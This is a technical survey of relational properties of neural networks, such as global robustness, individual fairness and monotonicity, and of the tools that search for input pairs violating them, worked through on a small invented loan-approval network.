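# Searching for input pairs that violate relational properties of neural networks

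## Relational properties and the input pairs that violate them

A neural network is a function whose numerical parameters come from training. It takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the entries on a loan application, and returns another list of numbers, often one score for each possible class. Some requirements concern one input at a time, such as that a photograph of a stop sign should get the label "stop sign". Others concern several inputs together. If two loan applications differ only in the applicant's sex, the bank should decide both the same way, and checking this requires comparing the two decisions.

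A relational property constrains a network's outputs for two or more inputs taken together. Two admissible inputs form a violating pair if their outputs together break the property. Researchers in software testing and formal verification have built many procedures to search for such pairs, because a single pair refutes the property and anyone can check it by running the network twice. A search that finds no violating pair is much harder to interpret.

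A small invented network will serve for most of the definitions below. It decides on loans from two features: income $i$, in thousands of dollars a year from 0 to 100, and sex $s$, which is 0 or 1. Two hidden neurons apply the function ReLU, which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(i - 20), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(40s - i), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 - h_2 - 5.$$

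The bank approves the loan when the score is at least zero.

### One input or two

Most work on verifying networks has aimed at local robustness. Take one particular input $x$, say a scan of a handwritten 7, and a small radius $\varepsilon$. The network $N$ is locally robust at $x$ if

$$\forall x' : \ \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(N(x')) = \mathrm{class}(N(x)).$$

This formula contains two inputs, but only one varies, because the tester has chosen $x$ in advance. The tester can compute the class of $x$ once, which leaves an ordinary question about how the network classifies the points in a small region. In a relational property such as global robustness, both inputs vary. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the essential difference between the two kinds of property.

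The difference matters in practice because a local guarantee applies only within its region. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, observe that no finite set of neighbourhoods can practically cover a high-dimensional input space, and that robustness in the checked neighbourhoods does not imply robustness in the others.

### Hyperproperties and k-safety

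The general theory comes from computer security. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as the set of its possible executions, each recorded as a trace, which is a sequence of states. A trace property is a set of allowed traces, and a system satisfies it if each of its traces belongs to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, one for each system that a policy allows. For example, a trace property can require the mean response time in each execution to be below one second, but requiring the mean over all executions to be below one second takes a hyperproperty, because whether one slow execution is acceptable depends on how fast the rest are.

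Some hyperproperties, called safety hyperproperties, are like ordinary safety properties in that a violation becomes visible after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it. The "bad thing" is a finite set of finite traces. If $k$ traces always suffice to show a violation, the hyperproperty is $k$-safety. Formally, a hyperproperty $\mathbf{S}$ is $k$-safety if for every system $T \notin \mathbf{S}$ there is a set $M$ of at most $k$ finite traces, each the beginning of some trace of $T$, such that every system $T'$ that also exhibits $M$ lies outside $\mathbf{S}$. The number $k$ can be large. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system splits a secret into $k$ shares and must never output all of them across its executions, so exposing a leak may take $k$ runs.

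For neural networks the traces nearly drop out of the picture. A trace of a feed-forward network is the list of values in its successive layers, and as Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) note in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, the input of a deterministic network fixes all of them. "For all pairs of traces" therefore means "for all pairs of inputs", and the $k$-safety properties of interest take the form

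$$\forall x_1, \dots, x_k : \ \mathrm{Pre}(x_1, \dots, x_k) \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{Post}(N(x_1), \dots, N(x_k)).$$

To refute such a property, one needs $k$ inputs that satisfy the precondition and whose outputs violate the postcondition, regardless of how the network behaves on other inputs. Checking them takes $k$ runs of the network and a comparison of the outputs. Nearly all the properties in this field have $k = 2$.

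A pair of inputs cannot refute a requirement about averages. If men and women must get loans at equal rates over the whole population, no two applicants can show that the bank violates this requirement, however differently it treats them, because its decisions about other applicants could make the rates equal. For the same reason, no finite set of slow responses can refute a bound on the mean response time over all executions.

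### Individual discrimination, checked by hand

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, state the fairness property that most search tools target. Divide the input features into protected attributes $P$, such as sex or race, and the rest. A pair $(x, x')$ is discriminatory if

- $x$ and $x'$ agree on every feature outside $P$,
- they differ on at least one feature in $P$, and
- the network gives them different decisions.

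A network is free of individual discrimination if no such pair exists in its input domain.

The loan network violates the property on a pair of applicants with an income of 30, one with $s = 0$ and one with $s = 1$. For the first, $h_1 = 10$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-30) = 0$, so the score is 5 and the bank approves. For the second, $h_1$ is again 10 but $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(40 - 30) = 10$, so the score is $-5$ and the bank refuses. The applicants have the same income and differ in the protected attribute, so their different decisions are enough to show the violation.

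Applicants with $s = 0$ get a loan if their income is at least 25, while those with $s = 1$ need at least 32.5. Every income from 25 to just under 32.5 therefore yields a discriminatory pair, and no other income does. A tester who tried only incomes of 20, 50 and 80 would find no such pair.

Other authors vary the precondition. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) formalises counterfactual fairness with a fixed swap of the protected attribute, so every input has exactly one partner. In the global fairness of Athavale and colleagues, the sensitive attributes must differ, but the remaining features only have to lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other. This looser precondition causes a problem, which the discussion of decision boundaries below explains.

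### Global robustness and monotonicity

The plainest form of global robustness concerns the stability of a numerical output. In the definition that Fukuda and colleagues use, a network is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-globally robust in its $\ell$-th output over a box-shaped domain $\Omega$ if

$$\forall x, x' \in \Omega : \ \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ |N_\ell(x) - N_\ell(x')| \le \delta,$$

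where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single feature. They motivate it with a controller for adaptive cruise control, which should not change its action drastically between two similar traffic situations.

For the loan network, let $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which is 500 dollars. Since $s$ takes only the values 0 and 1, two applicants within $\varepsilon$ of each other must have the same sex. The score rises by at most 2 for each additional thousand dollars, so their scores differ by at most 1, and the network is $(0.5, 1)$-globally robust. It is not $(0.5, 0.9)$-globally robust, because two applicants with $s = 1$ and incomes of 30 and 30.5 have scores of $-5$ and $-4$, which makes them a violating pair. A network can be globally robust and still discriminate.

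Monotonicity is the requirement that an output must not fall when a given feature rises. Wurm points out that regulation imposes it in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support. A violating pair for feature $j$, as *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) defines it, consists of inputs with

$$x_j \le x'_j, \qquad x_k = x'_k \ \text{ for all } k \ne j, \qquad N(x) > N(x').$$

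*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes strong monotonicity, which lets the other features change arbitrarily instead of requiring them to stay equal. In the loan network, the score never falls as income rises for either sex, so no pair violates the all-else-equal version. But an applicant with income 30 and $s = 0$ gets a loan while one with income 31 and $s = 1$ does not, which violates the strong version. Strong monotonicity is a very demanding requirement for a model with several useful features. Unless otherwise stated, "monotonicity" below means the all-else-equal kind.

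### Why classifiers need a confidence threshold

For a classifier it seems natural to replace "outputs within $\delta$" by "same class":

$$\forall x, x' : \ \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(N(x)) = \mathrm{class}(N(x')).$$

Every interesting classifier violates this property. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen attribute the violations to inputs near the decision boundaries, the surfaces at which the predicted class changes. Such inputs are unavoidable when the features are continuous. If the network puts inputs $a$ and $b$ in different classes, we can move from $a$ to $b$ in a straight line, in steps no longer than $\varepsilon$. The class must change at some step, and the two points on either side of that step are a violating pair. This argument applies however good the network is, as long as at least two classes actually occur and the domain contains the line.

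With $s = 0$, the loan network gives incomes of 24.8 and 25.2 scores of $-0.2$ and $0.2$, so it refuses the first applicant and approves the second. This pair is not evidence against the bank, because any rule that approves some applicants and refuses others by income has a pair like it.

The looser definition of fairness, which lets the non-sensitive features differ by up to $\varepsilon$, has the same problem. Suppose the decision depends on at least one continuous non-sensitive feature. If we change that feature in steps of at most $\varepsilon$, as before, but also switch the applicant's sex at every step, the decision changes at some step. The inputs before and after that step count as an "unfair" pair even if the network ignores sex entirely. Requiring the non-sensitive features to be exactly equal avoids this problem, since a network that ignores sex then passes.

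The usual repair is to make the requirement only for inputs that the network classifies with confidence. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence in a class $c$ by the gap between its score and the best score of any other class,

$$\mathcal{C}(x, c) = N(x)_c - \max_{c' \ne c} N(x)_{c'},$$

and say that a classifier is $\delta$-globally robust for $c$ if no permitted perturbation changes the class of any input with $\mathcal{C}(x, c) \ge \delta$. The permitted perturbations may be small changes to every pixel, or something visible such as a shift in brightness. Athavale and colleagues measure confidence instead by the largest probability that the network's softmax layer assigns; softmax is the function that turns raw scores into positive numbers with sum 1. Their property covers fairness as well as robustness:

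$$\forall x, x' : \ \mathrm{cond}(x, x', \varepsilon) \wedge \mathrm{conf}(N(x)) > \kappa \ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(N(x)) = \mathrm{class}(N(x')).$$

Here $\mathrm{cond}$ states how the inputs must be related. In both versions only one member of the pair has to be confident.

The walk from $a$ to $b$ defeats the earlier version but not this one, because the step that crosses the boundary normally joins two inputs of low confidence. A violation requires the gap to fall from $\delta$ to zero within a single step. If no score can move by more than $K\varepsilon$ over a distance $\varepsilon$, the gap can shrink by at most $2K\varepsilon$, so no violation is possible when $\delta$ is larger than that. The loan network has one score instead of a gap, but the same reasoning applies. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the score moves by at most 1, so every applicant whose score is more than 1 away from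 zero keeps the same decision.

If the threshold is high enough, the property covers hardly any inputs, so "globally robust" means little without the value of $\delta$ or $\kappa$. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore set out to compute the smallest $\delta$ at which a given classifier is robust.

### Properties that no pair refutes

All the properties so far begin "for all $x$ and all $x'$". Some relational requirements instead begin "for every execution there exists another", and for these the idea of a violating pair has no meaning. *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (Correnson, Nießen et al., 2024) gives the example of a program that counts votes for candidates A and B. Symmetry requires that for every execution there is another in which the two running totals are swapped. In a faulty version, a vote for B sets B's total to A's total plus one. Showing that symmetry fails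 requires an execution and a proof that no other execution mirrors it. Testing a thousand other executions without finding a match does not prove this, because the next one might match.

Ordinary bug-finding explores only some of a program's executions, so it cannot directly refute a "for all, there exists" property. Correnson and colleagues combine two engines for symbolic execution, a technique that runs a program on symbols and collects logical conditions on them. One engine finds an execution, and the other encodes the condition that no execution matches it. Hsu, Sánchez and Bonakdarpour (2020) explain in *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties* that a property with two universal quantifiers reduces to a standard check on a doubled system. The negation of a "for all, there exists" property is "there exists a trace such that all others fail", which they check with a solver for quantified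 Boolean formulas.

Some properties of neural networks also have this form. A backdoor is a small patch of fixed values that forces the network to output a chosen class when written over part of any input. A network is therefore free of backdoors if, for every patch, some input carrying that patch is not assigned the chosen class. Refuting this property requires finding a patch and proving that it works on all inputs. Wurm shows that, when patch values come from a finite set, deciding whether a backdoor exists is harder in the worst case than certifying robustness, under the standard assumption that the polynomial hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse.

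### Falsifiers, verifiers and the two-copy network

Falsifiers and verifiers both check "for all pairs" properties. A falsifier searches for violations, so it can refute a property but never prove it. A sound verifier reports a property as proved only if no violation exists in the encoded model and domain. It is also complete if it always returns a proof when the property holds and a violation when it does not. Many fast verifiers use approximate bounds, which makes them incomplete. They may report spurious counterexamples, which are pairs that don't violate the property when run through the network.

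A simple construction lets tools for single-input properties handle pairs. Duplicate the network, feed $x$ to one copy and $x'$ to the other, and regard the result as one larger network:

$$(x, x') \ \mapsto\ (N(x), N(x')).$$

With the precondition linking the inputs, this is the two-copy network, and a violating pair of $N$ is now a single bad input to it. Athavale and colleagues call this step self-composition, a term from programming-language research. It rests on Clarkson and Schneider's general theorem that a system satisfies a $k$-safety hyperproperty exactly when its $k$-fold product satisfies a corresponding ordinary safety property. For the loan network, the two copies can share the income $i$, with $s = 0$ fixed in one and $s = 1$ in the other. The only input left is $i$, and the discriminatory pair from before is the point $i = 30$.

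The problem remains hard even with this construction. Wurm proves that deciding monotonicity and deciding counterfactual fairness are both co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, the same complexity as robustness certification. Checking a violating pair is quick, but no known method can efficiently find one or rule one out for every network.

Tool support for the two-copy form is recent. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the common language for writing queries to neural network verifiers, assumed a single network with one input and one output. Users had to merge the copies into one model file by hand, which kept solvers from using deductions about one copy for the other. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds a declaration that a second network is equal to the first, and lists monotonicity and global robustness as uses for it. A solver then returns either a concrete input for each copy or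 "unsatisfiable", which means that no violating pair exists.

That verdict holds for the model as the solver encodes it. Roy and colleagues stress that many solvers treat networks as functions on the real numbers, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at each step. A proof over the reals can therefore miss a violation that rounding creates. The new standard still permits such proofs, but only when the person writing the query declares the variables as real and so accepts the risk.

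## Turning a relational property into a search objective

Running the network on each input shows whether a pair violates a property, but a yes-or-no result doesn't help choose which pair to try next. In the loan network, neither an income of 33 nor an income of 50 yields a discriminatory pair, although 33 is just above the violating range and 50 is far above it. Most falsifiers therefore compute a violation margin $V(x, x')$, which is positive when the pair violates the property and rises as the pair gets closer to a violation or deeper into one. The search then maximises $V$ and can stop at the first pair with a positive margin.

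### Formulas for the margin

Write $f$ for the network output under test. Output stability and monotonicity already compare numbers, so their margins are immediate:

$$V_{\text{stab}} = |f(x) - f(x')| - \delta, \qquad V_{\text{mono}} = f(x) - f(x') \ \text{ for } x_j \le x'_j .$$

Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, use the opposite sign, so their "satisfaction function" is non-negative exactly when the outputs meet the requirement. They translate "or" between inequalities into a maximum and "and" into a minimum.

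The same translation gives a margin for discrimination. If the bank approves at a score of zero or more, a pair is discriminatory when one score is positive and the other negative:

$$V_{\text{disc}} = \min\big(\max(f(x), f(x')),\ -\min(f(x), f(x'))\big).$$

At an income of 30, the two scores are 5 and $-5$, so the margin is 5. At 33, they are 8 and 1, so the margin is $-1$. At 50, both are 25, so the margin is $-25$. The margin now distinguishes the near miss from the distant one.

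A margin of exactly zero needs a direct check, because the two applicants may or may not get different decisions. At an income of 25, one applicant scores 0 and gets the loan while the other doesn't, but at 32.5, one applicant scores 0 and both get the loan. *DASH* (2026), which searches for changes to a single input that produce a desired output, keeps searching until the output is beyond its target by at least a small safety margin $\mu$.

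A simpler objective for discrimination is the difference $|f(x) - f(x')|$, but maximizing it can lead the search to pairs that receive the same decision. In the loan network, this difference is largest at an income of 0, where the scores are $-5$ and $-45$ and the bank refuses both applicants.

*Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das, Mohalik and colleagues, 2021) uses an even simpler objective. To break a requirement such as $o_1 \le o_2$ between two outputs, the search maximises $o_1$ alone and checks the full requirement on every input it tries. On ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, it found every violation that the other tools reported, usually faster. The method looks less promising for relational properties, because the outputs for two similar inputs tend to rise together. In the loan network, for example, maximising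 one applicant's score leads to an income of 100, where everyone gets a loan.

Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, cover robustness, fairness and monotonicity with one template: if $x - x'$ lies within given bounds, feature by feature, then $f(x) - f(x')$ must lie between $\underline{\epsilon}$ and $\overline{\epsilon}$. The margin is the amount by which the output difference escapes its bounds,

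$$V = \max\big(f(x) - f(x') - \overline{\epsilon},\ \ \underline{\epsilon} - (f(x) - f(x'))\big),$$

and they ask an optimisation solver for the pair that maximises it. Their fairness property limits how far the scores differ, which isn't the same as requiring equal decisions. Two applicants can have very different scores and both get the loan.

A pair $(x, x')$ violates global robustness with confidence threshold $\delta$ when the network confidently classifies $x$ as $c$ but assigns $x'$ to another class, so the margin is $\min(\mathcal{C}(x,c) - \delta,\ -\mathcal{C}(x',c))$. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's "hyper-adversarial attack", described in a later section, instead optimises a weighted combination of the two confidences.

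### Keeping the pair admissible

A pair violates the property only if it satisfies the precondition, however large its margin. The most reliable way to ensure that the precondition holds is to choose search variables that can only produce admissible pairs.

| Property | What the search varies | The pair it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Output stability | a base input $x$ and an offset $d$ with every $\lvert d_k \rvert \le \varepsilon$ | $x$ and $x + d$, clipped to the domain |
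| Monotonicity in feature $j$ | the other features $z$ and two values $u, v$ | $(z, \min(u,v))$ and $(z, \max(u,v))$ |
| Individual discrimination | the shared features $z$ and two protected values $a \ne a'$ | $(z, a)$ and $(z, a')$ |

Boetius and Leue build such constructions out of network layers, using identities such as $\max(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + b$. The layers aren't trained. They reproduce the set of admissible pairs exactly, and a gradient can pass through them. (Their version of monotonicity lets the other features differ, so it is the strong kind.)

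Protected attributes usually take a few discrete values, so a tester can try them all. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does this for each input, which takes computation proportional to the number of combinations of protected values. If no combination changes the decision, the method keeps the variant whose output differs most from the original's and alters the unprotected features of both inputs identically.

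With projection, the search changes both inputs freely and then moves them back to an admissible pair. For output stability, it can clip both inputs to the domain and then, for each feature in which they differ by more than $\varepsilon$, move the two values towards their midpoint until the gap is $\varepsilon$. For discrimination, it can replace the two values of each unprotected feature with their average. These features then move by the average of the two steps, which is proportional to the step that a search over shared features would have taken. Projection therefore gains little over building the constraint in for discrimination.

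Clipping an input to its domain can also change its meaning. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the code 100 in the country field means that the country is missing. The search lowers the code by one and clips it to 39, the highest valid country code. The result lies in the domain, but it now specifies a country for a person whose country was unknown.

The third option is to subtract a penalty from the objective:

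$$V(x,x') - \lambda \max(0,\ \|x - x'\|_\infty - \varepsilon).$$

Penalties can handle preconditions that are awkward to build in or project onto, but the weight $\lambda$ has to be large enough. Suppose we look for an output-stability violation among applicants with $s = 1$ in the loan network, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1.5$. Between incomes of 20 and 40, the score rises by 2 per thousand dollars, so moving the two incomes apart increases the score difference faster than it increases the penalty. The search settles on incomes of 20 and 40, a pair that is far from admissible. An admissible pair becomes the best one only when $\lambda$ exceeds 2, the steepest slope of the score. For a real network, nobody knows that slope in advance, and finding it is close to the problem the search was meant to solve. A tester who uses a penalty must therefore always check the final pair against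 the precondition.

### Why the gradient can vanish

Searching by following the gradient of $V$, the direction in which $V$ rises fastest, runs into a difficulty for pairs of inputs to a ReLU network.

A ReLU network is piecewise affine. Its input space divides into regions, and within each region the same hidden neurons are active and $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ for some fixed $w$ and $b$. Take a base input $x$ and an offset $d$, and let $D(x, d) = f(x + d) - f(x)$. If $x$ and $x + d$ lie in the same region,

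$$D(x,d) = w \cdot (x + d) + b - w \cdot x - b = w \cdot d .$$

Here $D$ does not depend on the base input $x$, so its gradient with respect to $x$ is zero. Its gradient with respect to the offset $d$ is $w$, so the search soon reaches $d_k = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(w_k)$, where the difference is $\varepsilon \sum_k |w_k|$, and stops. A larger difference may exist in a steeper region elsewhere, but the gradient does not indicate where that region is.

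If $x + d$ lies in a different region, with weights $w'$ and constant $b'$, then

$$D(x,d) = w' \cdot (x+d) + b' - w \cdot x - b, \qquad \nabla_x D = w' - w .$$

The search can now move in a direction given by the difference of the two local gradients, $w' - w$. In a large network, two inputs at distance $\varepsilon$ probably differ in the state of at least a few neurons, so this difference should be exactly zero less often than in small examples. But it still describes only the two regions that the pair currently occupies.

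Smooth activation functions reduce the problem but don't remove it. With them, the gradient in $x$ for a small offset $d$ is roughly $H d$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, so it shrinks in proportion to the offset. In a ReLU network, $H$ is zero inside every linear region.

The same cancellation affects discrimination if the search maximises the score difference. At an income of 50, the two loan applicants lie in the same region and have equal scores, so the difference and its slope are both zero. $V_{\text{disc}}$ works better here because it measures how far the scores are from the decision boundary. It rises steadily as income falls from 50 to 30, where the violation is greatest. Below an income of 20 it is also flat, because the score for $s = 0$ is constant at $-5$.

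Moving both inputs toward the boundary isn't always enough to find a violation, because, as Zhang and colleagues warn, two inputs close to each other are likely to cross it together. The formula for $V_{\text{disc}}$ shows the same problem, since the margin can never exceed half the difference between the scores. The search therefore has to find a place where the scores differ and the boundary runs between them. Zhang and colleagues look for one using the gradients at both inputs, and the next section describes their method.

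### A one-dimensional example

Let $f(x) = 10 \cdot \max(0, x - 0.9)$ on the interval from 0 to 1. The property requires that whenever two inputs are at most 0.05 apart, their outputs differ by at most 0.4. The steepest slope is 10, so the largest possible difference is $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, which violates the property.

Pair each base point $x$ between 0 and 0.95 with $x + 0.05$. The difference is

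$$D(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x \le 0.85 \\ 10\,(x - 0.85) & 0.85 < x < 0.9 \\ 0.5 & x \ge 0.9 . \end{cases}$$

Base points above 0.89, about 6% of the range, violate the property. Those below 0.85, about 89%, give no gradient. The gradient leads from a pair that satisfies the property to one that violates it only between 0.85 and 0.89, about 4% of the range. Following the gradient from a random start therefore finds a violation about 10% of the time, compared with about 6% for testing random pairs.

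Letting the offset $d$ vary as well doesn't help at the flat base points, because $w = 0$ there and the gradient in $d$ is also zero. The gradient in $x$ can be zero even when $f$ isn't flat. If we add $x$ to $f$, the output rises everywhere, but every pair with a base point below 0.85 differs by exactly 0.05, so the gradient in $x$ is still zero.

It helps to examine several parts of the input space. *DASH*, though it changes only one input, generates candidates from the local affine models at several points because these points may lie in different regions. Das and colleagues sample inputs at random instead of using gradients, keep the best, and shrink the sampling ranges to exclude worse ones. Their stated reason is that the gradient of a ReLU network is undefined at some inputs, but this rarely matters in practice because a random input almost never lands on such a point. The flat parts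 are a stronger reason to sample, although sampling also provides no guidance until a sample lands outside them.

### Running standard attacks on general properties

Adversarial attacks are algorithms that search for a change to an input that alters its predicted class. Good implementations have existed for years, but they accept only robustness problems. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) extends them to much more general properties. Its tool, DNNF, adds layers around the network so that any violation of the original property becomes a change of class.

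The DNNF example uses DroNet, a network that steers a small drone from camera images. The property requires the steering angle to stay within 5 degrees of zero whenever the predicted probability of collision is at most 0.1.

1. It negates the property and splits the result into separate cases, each a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. DroNet gives two cases, in which the collision probability is low and the drone steers too far left or too far right.
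2. For each case it puts a linear layer in front of the network, which stretches the unit cube $[0,1]^n$ to the permitted range of each input.
3. It copies the inputs to the end of the network, next to the outputs, so that an inequality can mention both.
4. It adds one neuron per inequality. For an inequality $a \cdot v \le b$, where $v$ lists the outputs and inputs, the neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a \cdot v - b)$, which is zero exactly when the inequality holds.
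5. A final layer compares the sum of these neurons with the constant 0. A positive sum means "no violation", and a sum of zero means that the input violates the original property.

An attack then tries to change an input so that it leaves the "no violation" class. Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds exactly when all the resulting robustness properties hold. To handle strict inequalities, the reduction replaces "less than $b$" with "at most the largest machine number below $b$".

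They compared five attacks and a random fuzzer with four verifiers of the time. On 100 problems for networks that steer a car, the verifiers found 33 violations, while the attacks found 82, including all 33. The verifiers couldn't process the architecture of DroNet, which has more than 475,000 neurons, but two of the attacks found violations of all ten properties. The fuzzer found the most violations of any falsifier on ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, but none on the car networks, which have 30,000. The reduction is still in use. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) train a network to imitate a physical system, attack the network through DNNF, and replay each violation on the system itself.

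These are mostly properties of single inputs, but Shriver and colleagues also explain how to treat several networks as one by joining their inputs and their outputs. They tested this on 291 properties that require two different image classifiers to agree. The method also applies to two copies of the same network, provided that the tester can express both halves of the relational property.

The precondition that $x$ and $x'$ be within $\varepsilon$ of each other is a set of linear inequalities that link the two copies of the network. The published algorithm allows such inequalities and turns them into neurons at the end of the network, where they act as penalties. The 2021 implementation accepted only a separate range for each input, so a tester using it has to build the link into the network, for example with a layer that takes $x$ and a difference $d$ from their ranges and passes $x$ to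 one copy and $x + d$ to the other.

The postcondition has to break down into linear inequalities. Output stability gives two cases, one for each sign of the difference, and so does discrimination in a yes-or-no decision. For a classifier with ten classes, "the two classes differ" splits into 90 cases, one for each ordered pair of classes, and each case needs 18 inequalities to specify which class has the highest score in each copy. The copied inputs are needed when the allowed output difference depends on the distance between $x$ and $x'$, as it does in Lipschitz continuity, which limits the slope of the network.

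The reduction makes more attacks available, but the objective is still flat in the same places. For output stability, the neuron that an attack must drive to zero computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta - (f(x+d) - f(x)))$, and its gradient in $x$ vanishes wherever the gradient of the difference does. In the one-dimensional example, this neuron equals 0.4 for every base point up to 0.85, so an attack that starts there and runs once will fail. On the 291 agreement properties, the most successful attack was projected gradient descent, which Shriver and colleagues restarted from new random inputs until it succeeded or ran out of time. They suspect the restarts explain much of its advantage.

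## Gradient search for individual discrimination

One discriminatory pair is enough to show that a network violates individual fairness, but most tools try to find as many as they can. Zhang and colleagues argue that pairs from different parts of the input space show where a network discriminates, and that developers can add the pairs to the training data and retrain. The tools therefore search in two phases. The global phase starts from records spread across the training data and changes each one until it belongs to a discriminatory pair. The local phase then makes small changes to each of these inputs to find more pairs nearby.

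The local phase relies on violations being close together. In the loan network, incomes from 25 to 32.5 are discriminatory. Someone who has found one of them can find the others by taking small steps, whereas a random income falls in that range only 7.5% of the time.

AEQUITAS, a tool from 2018, searches in two phases, largely at random. *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), which adds gradients to both phases. The 2021 paper discussed in the previous section is an extended version of the 2020 paper.

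### ADF step by step

The global phase goes through these steps for each starting record.

1. **Choose a seed.** ADF groups similar training records with the K-means clustering algorithm and takes seeds from the clusters in turn, a step that *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial* (2022) describes. Otherwise most seeds could come from the most common kind of applicant.
2. **Check it.** ADF tries the other protected values in the seed $x$, as described earlier. If one of them changes the decision, it saves $x$ and goes on to the next seed.
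3. **Choose a partner.** Otherwise it keeps the version with the most different output as the partner $x'$.
4. **Compute two gradients.** Let $g$ be the gradient at $x$, and $g'$ the gradient at $x'$, of the training loss, which measures how badly the output fits the true label. For each unprotected feature $a$, ADF sets

$$\mathrm{dir}_a = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sign}(g_a) & \text{if } \mathrm{sign}(g_a) = \mathrm{sign}(g'_a) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

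5. **Move.** It changes each unprotected feature by one unit in that direction, clips the result to the domain, and returns to step 2. After ten rounds it gives up on the seed.

Zhang and colleagues follow one record from Census Income, a dataset for predicting whether an adult earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. The record describes a man who works 40 hours a week, and changing his sex doesn't affect the prediction. One round of ADF alters five features, including the weekly hours, which rise to 41, and the country code, which clipping distorts as described earlier. Changing the sex in the new record changes the prediction.

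The published pseudocode for the check replaces one protected attribute at a time, although the text counts all combinations of protected values. The pseudocode would therefore miss cases where the network's decision changes only when sex and race change together. This cannot have affected the experiments on tabular data, which had one protected attribute each.

The local phase uses the gradients the other way round. It already has two different decisions and wants to keep them, so it prefers features that hardly affect the output. It picks an unprotected feature $a$ with probability proportional to

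$$\frac{1}{|g_a| + |g'_a|},$$

moves it one unit up or down at random, and checks the result. In the Census example, weekly hours get 61% of the probability. Lowering them from 41 to 40 gives another discriminatory pair.

The tools' published totals count the distinct inputs $x$ for which changing the protected values can change the decision. Two people who differ only by one hour of work a week therefore count as two, even if the network discriminates against both for the same reason.

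### Why pushing one input is not enough

An ordinary adversarial attack pushes $x$ towards the decision boundary until its class changes. If the tester compares $x$ with its partner only then, the partner may have crossed the boundary too. Suppose the bank approves a loan applicant with $s = 0$ and an income of 40. The attack lowers the income until the bank refuses, just below 25. By then the bank also refuses the partner with $s = 1$, whose decision changed at 32.5. The attack has passed through all the discriminatory incomes, between 25 and 32.5, without the tester comparing the two applicants.

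Starting from the applicant with $s = 1$ would have worked, because that applicant crosses the boundary first, but the steps must still be small. With steps of 10, an attack that starts at an income of 34 moves to 24, where the bank refuses both applicants. If a step shifts both scores by the same amount, the pair is discriminatory only while the boundary lies between the two scores, so the search must land in a range as wide as the difference between them. This is why ADF picks the partner with the largest difference and checks the pair after every step.

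The rule about signs is harder to justify, because gradients with the same sign need not be equal. In the loan network, the slopes at an income of 30 are 1 and 2. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the difference between the gradients is zero on features where the signs agree, so the output difference is probably at a minimum there and any move may enlarge it. The rule actually moves both inputs towards the boundary together. It also skips features whose gradients have opposite signs, which would separate the two scores fastest.

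The search can also stop when the signs of the two gradients disagree. At an income of 15, the score for $s = 0$ is flat while the score for $s = 1$ rises with income. The signs are therefore 0 and 1, and ADF stays at 15 for all ten rounds, although one gradient points the right way. A seed that the network already misclassifies causes another problem, because the pseudocode uses the loss for the true label, and raising that loss pushes a misclassified input further from the boundary.

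An experiment on text shows how much the second gradient helps. Zhang and colleagues tested networks that label online comments as toxic or not, treating words for countries, religions, races and ethnic groups as protected values. For one network and the "country" attribute, random word changes found 29 discriminatory comments, a standard attack on $x$ alone found 119, and ADF found 131. Over all 16 cases, ADF found 22% more than that attack and 18% more than a second attack that ADF also adapted. Most of ADF's gain over random search therefore comes from using a gradient at all.

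### The 24.95-fold yield

Zhang and colleagues trained six-layer fully connected networks on three tabular datasets, Census Income, German Credit and Bank Marketing. They compared ADF with AEQUITAS on six combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They gave each tool 1,000 global attempts, or 600 on the small German Credit dataset, and 1,000 local trials for each discriminatory input found in the global phase. With age as the protected attribute, ADF found 256,980 discriminatory inputs on Census Income and AEQUITAS found 6,045. On German Credit, also with age protected, ADF found 233,664 and AEQUITAS 38,479. Across the six combinations, ADF found about 6 to 43 times as many discriminatory inputs as AEQUITAS, and the mean of these ratios is the reported 24.95.

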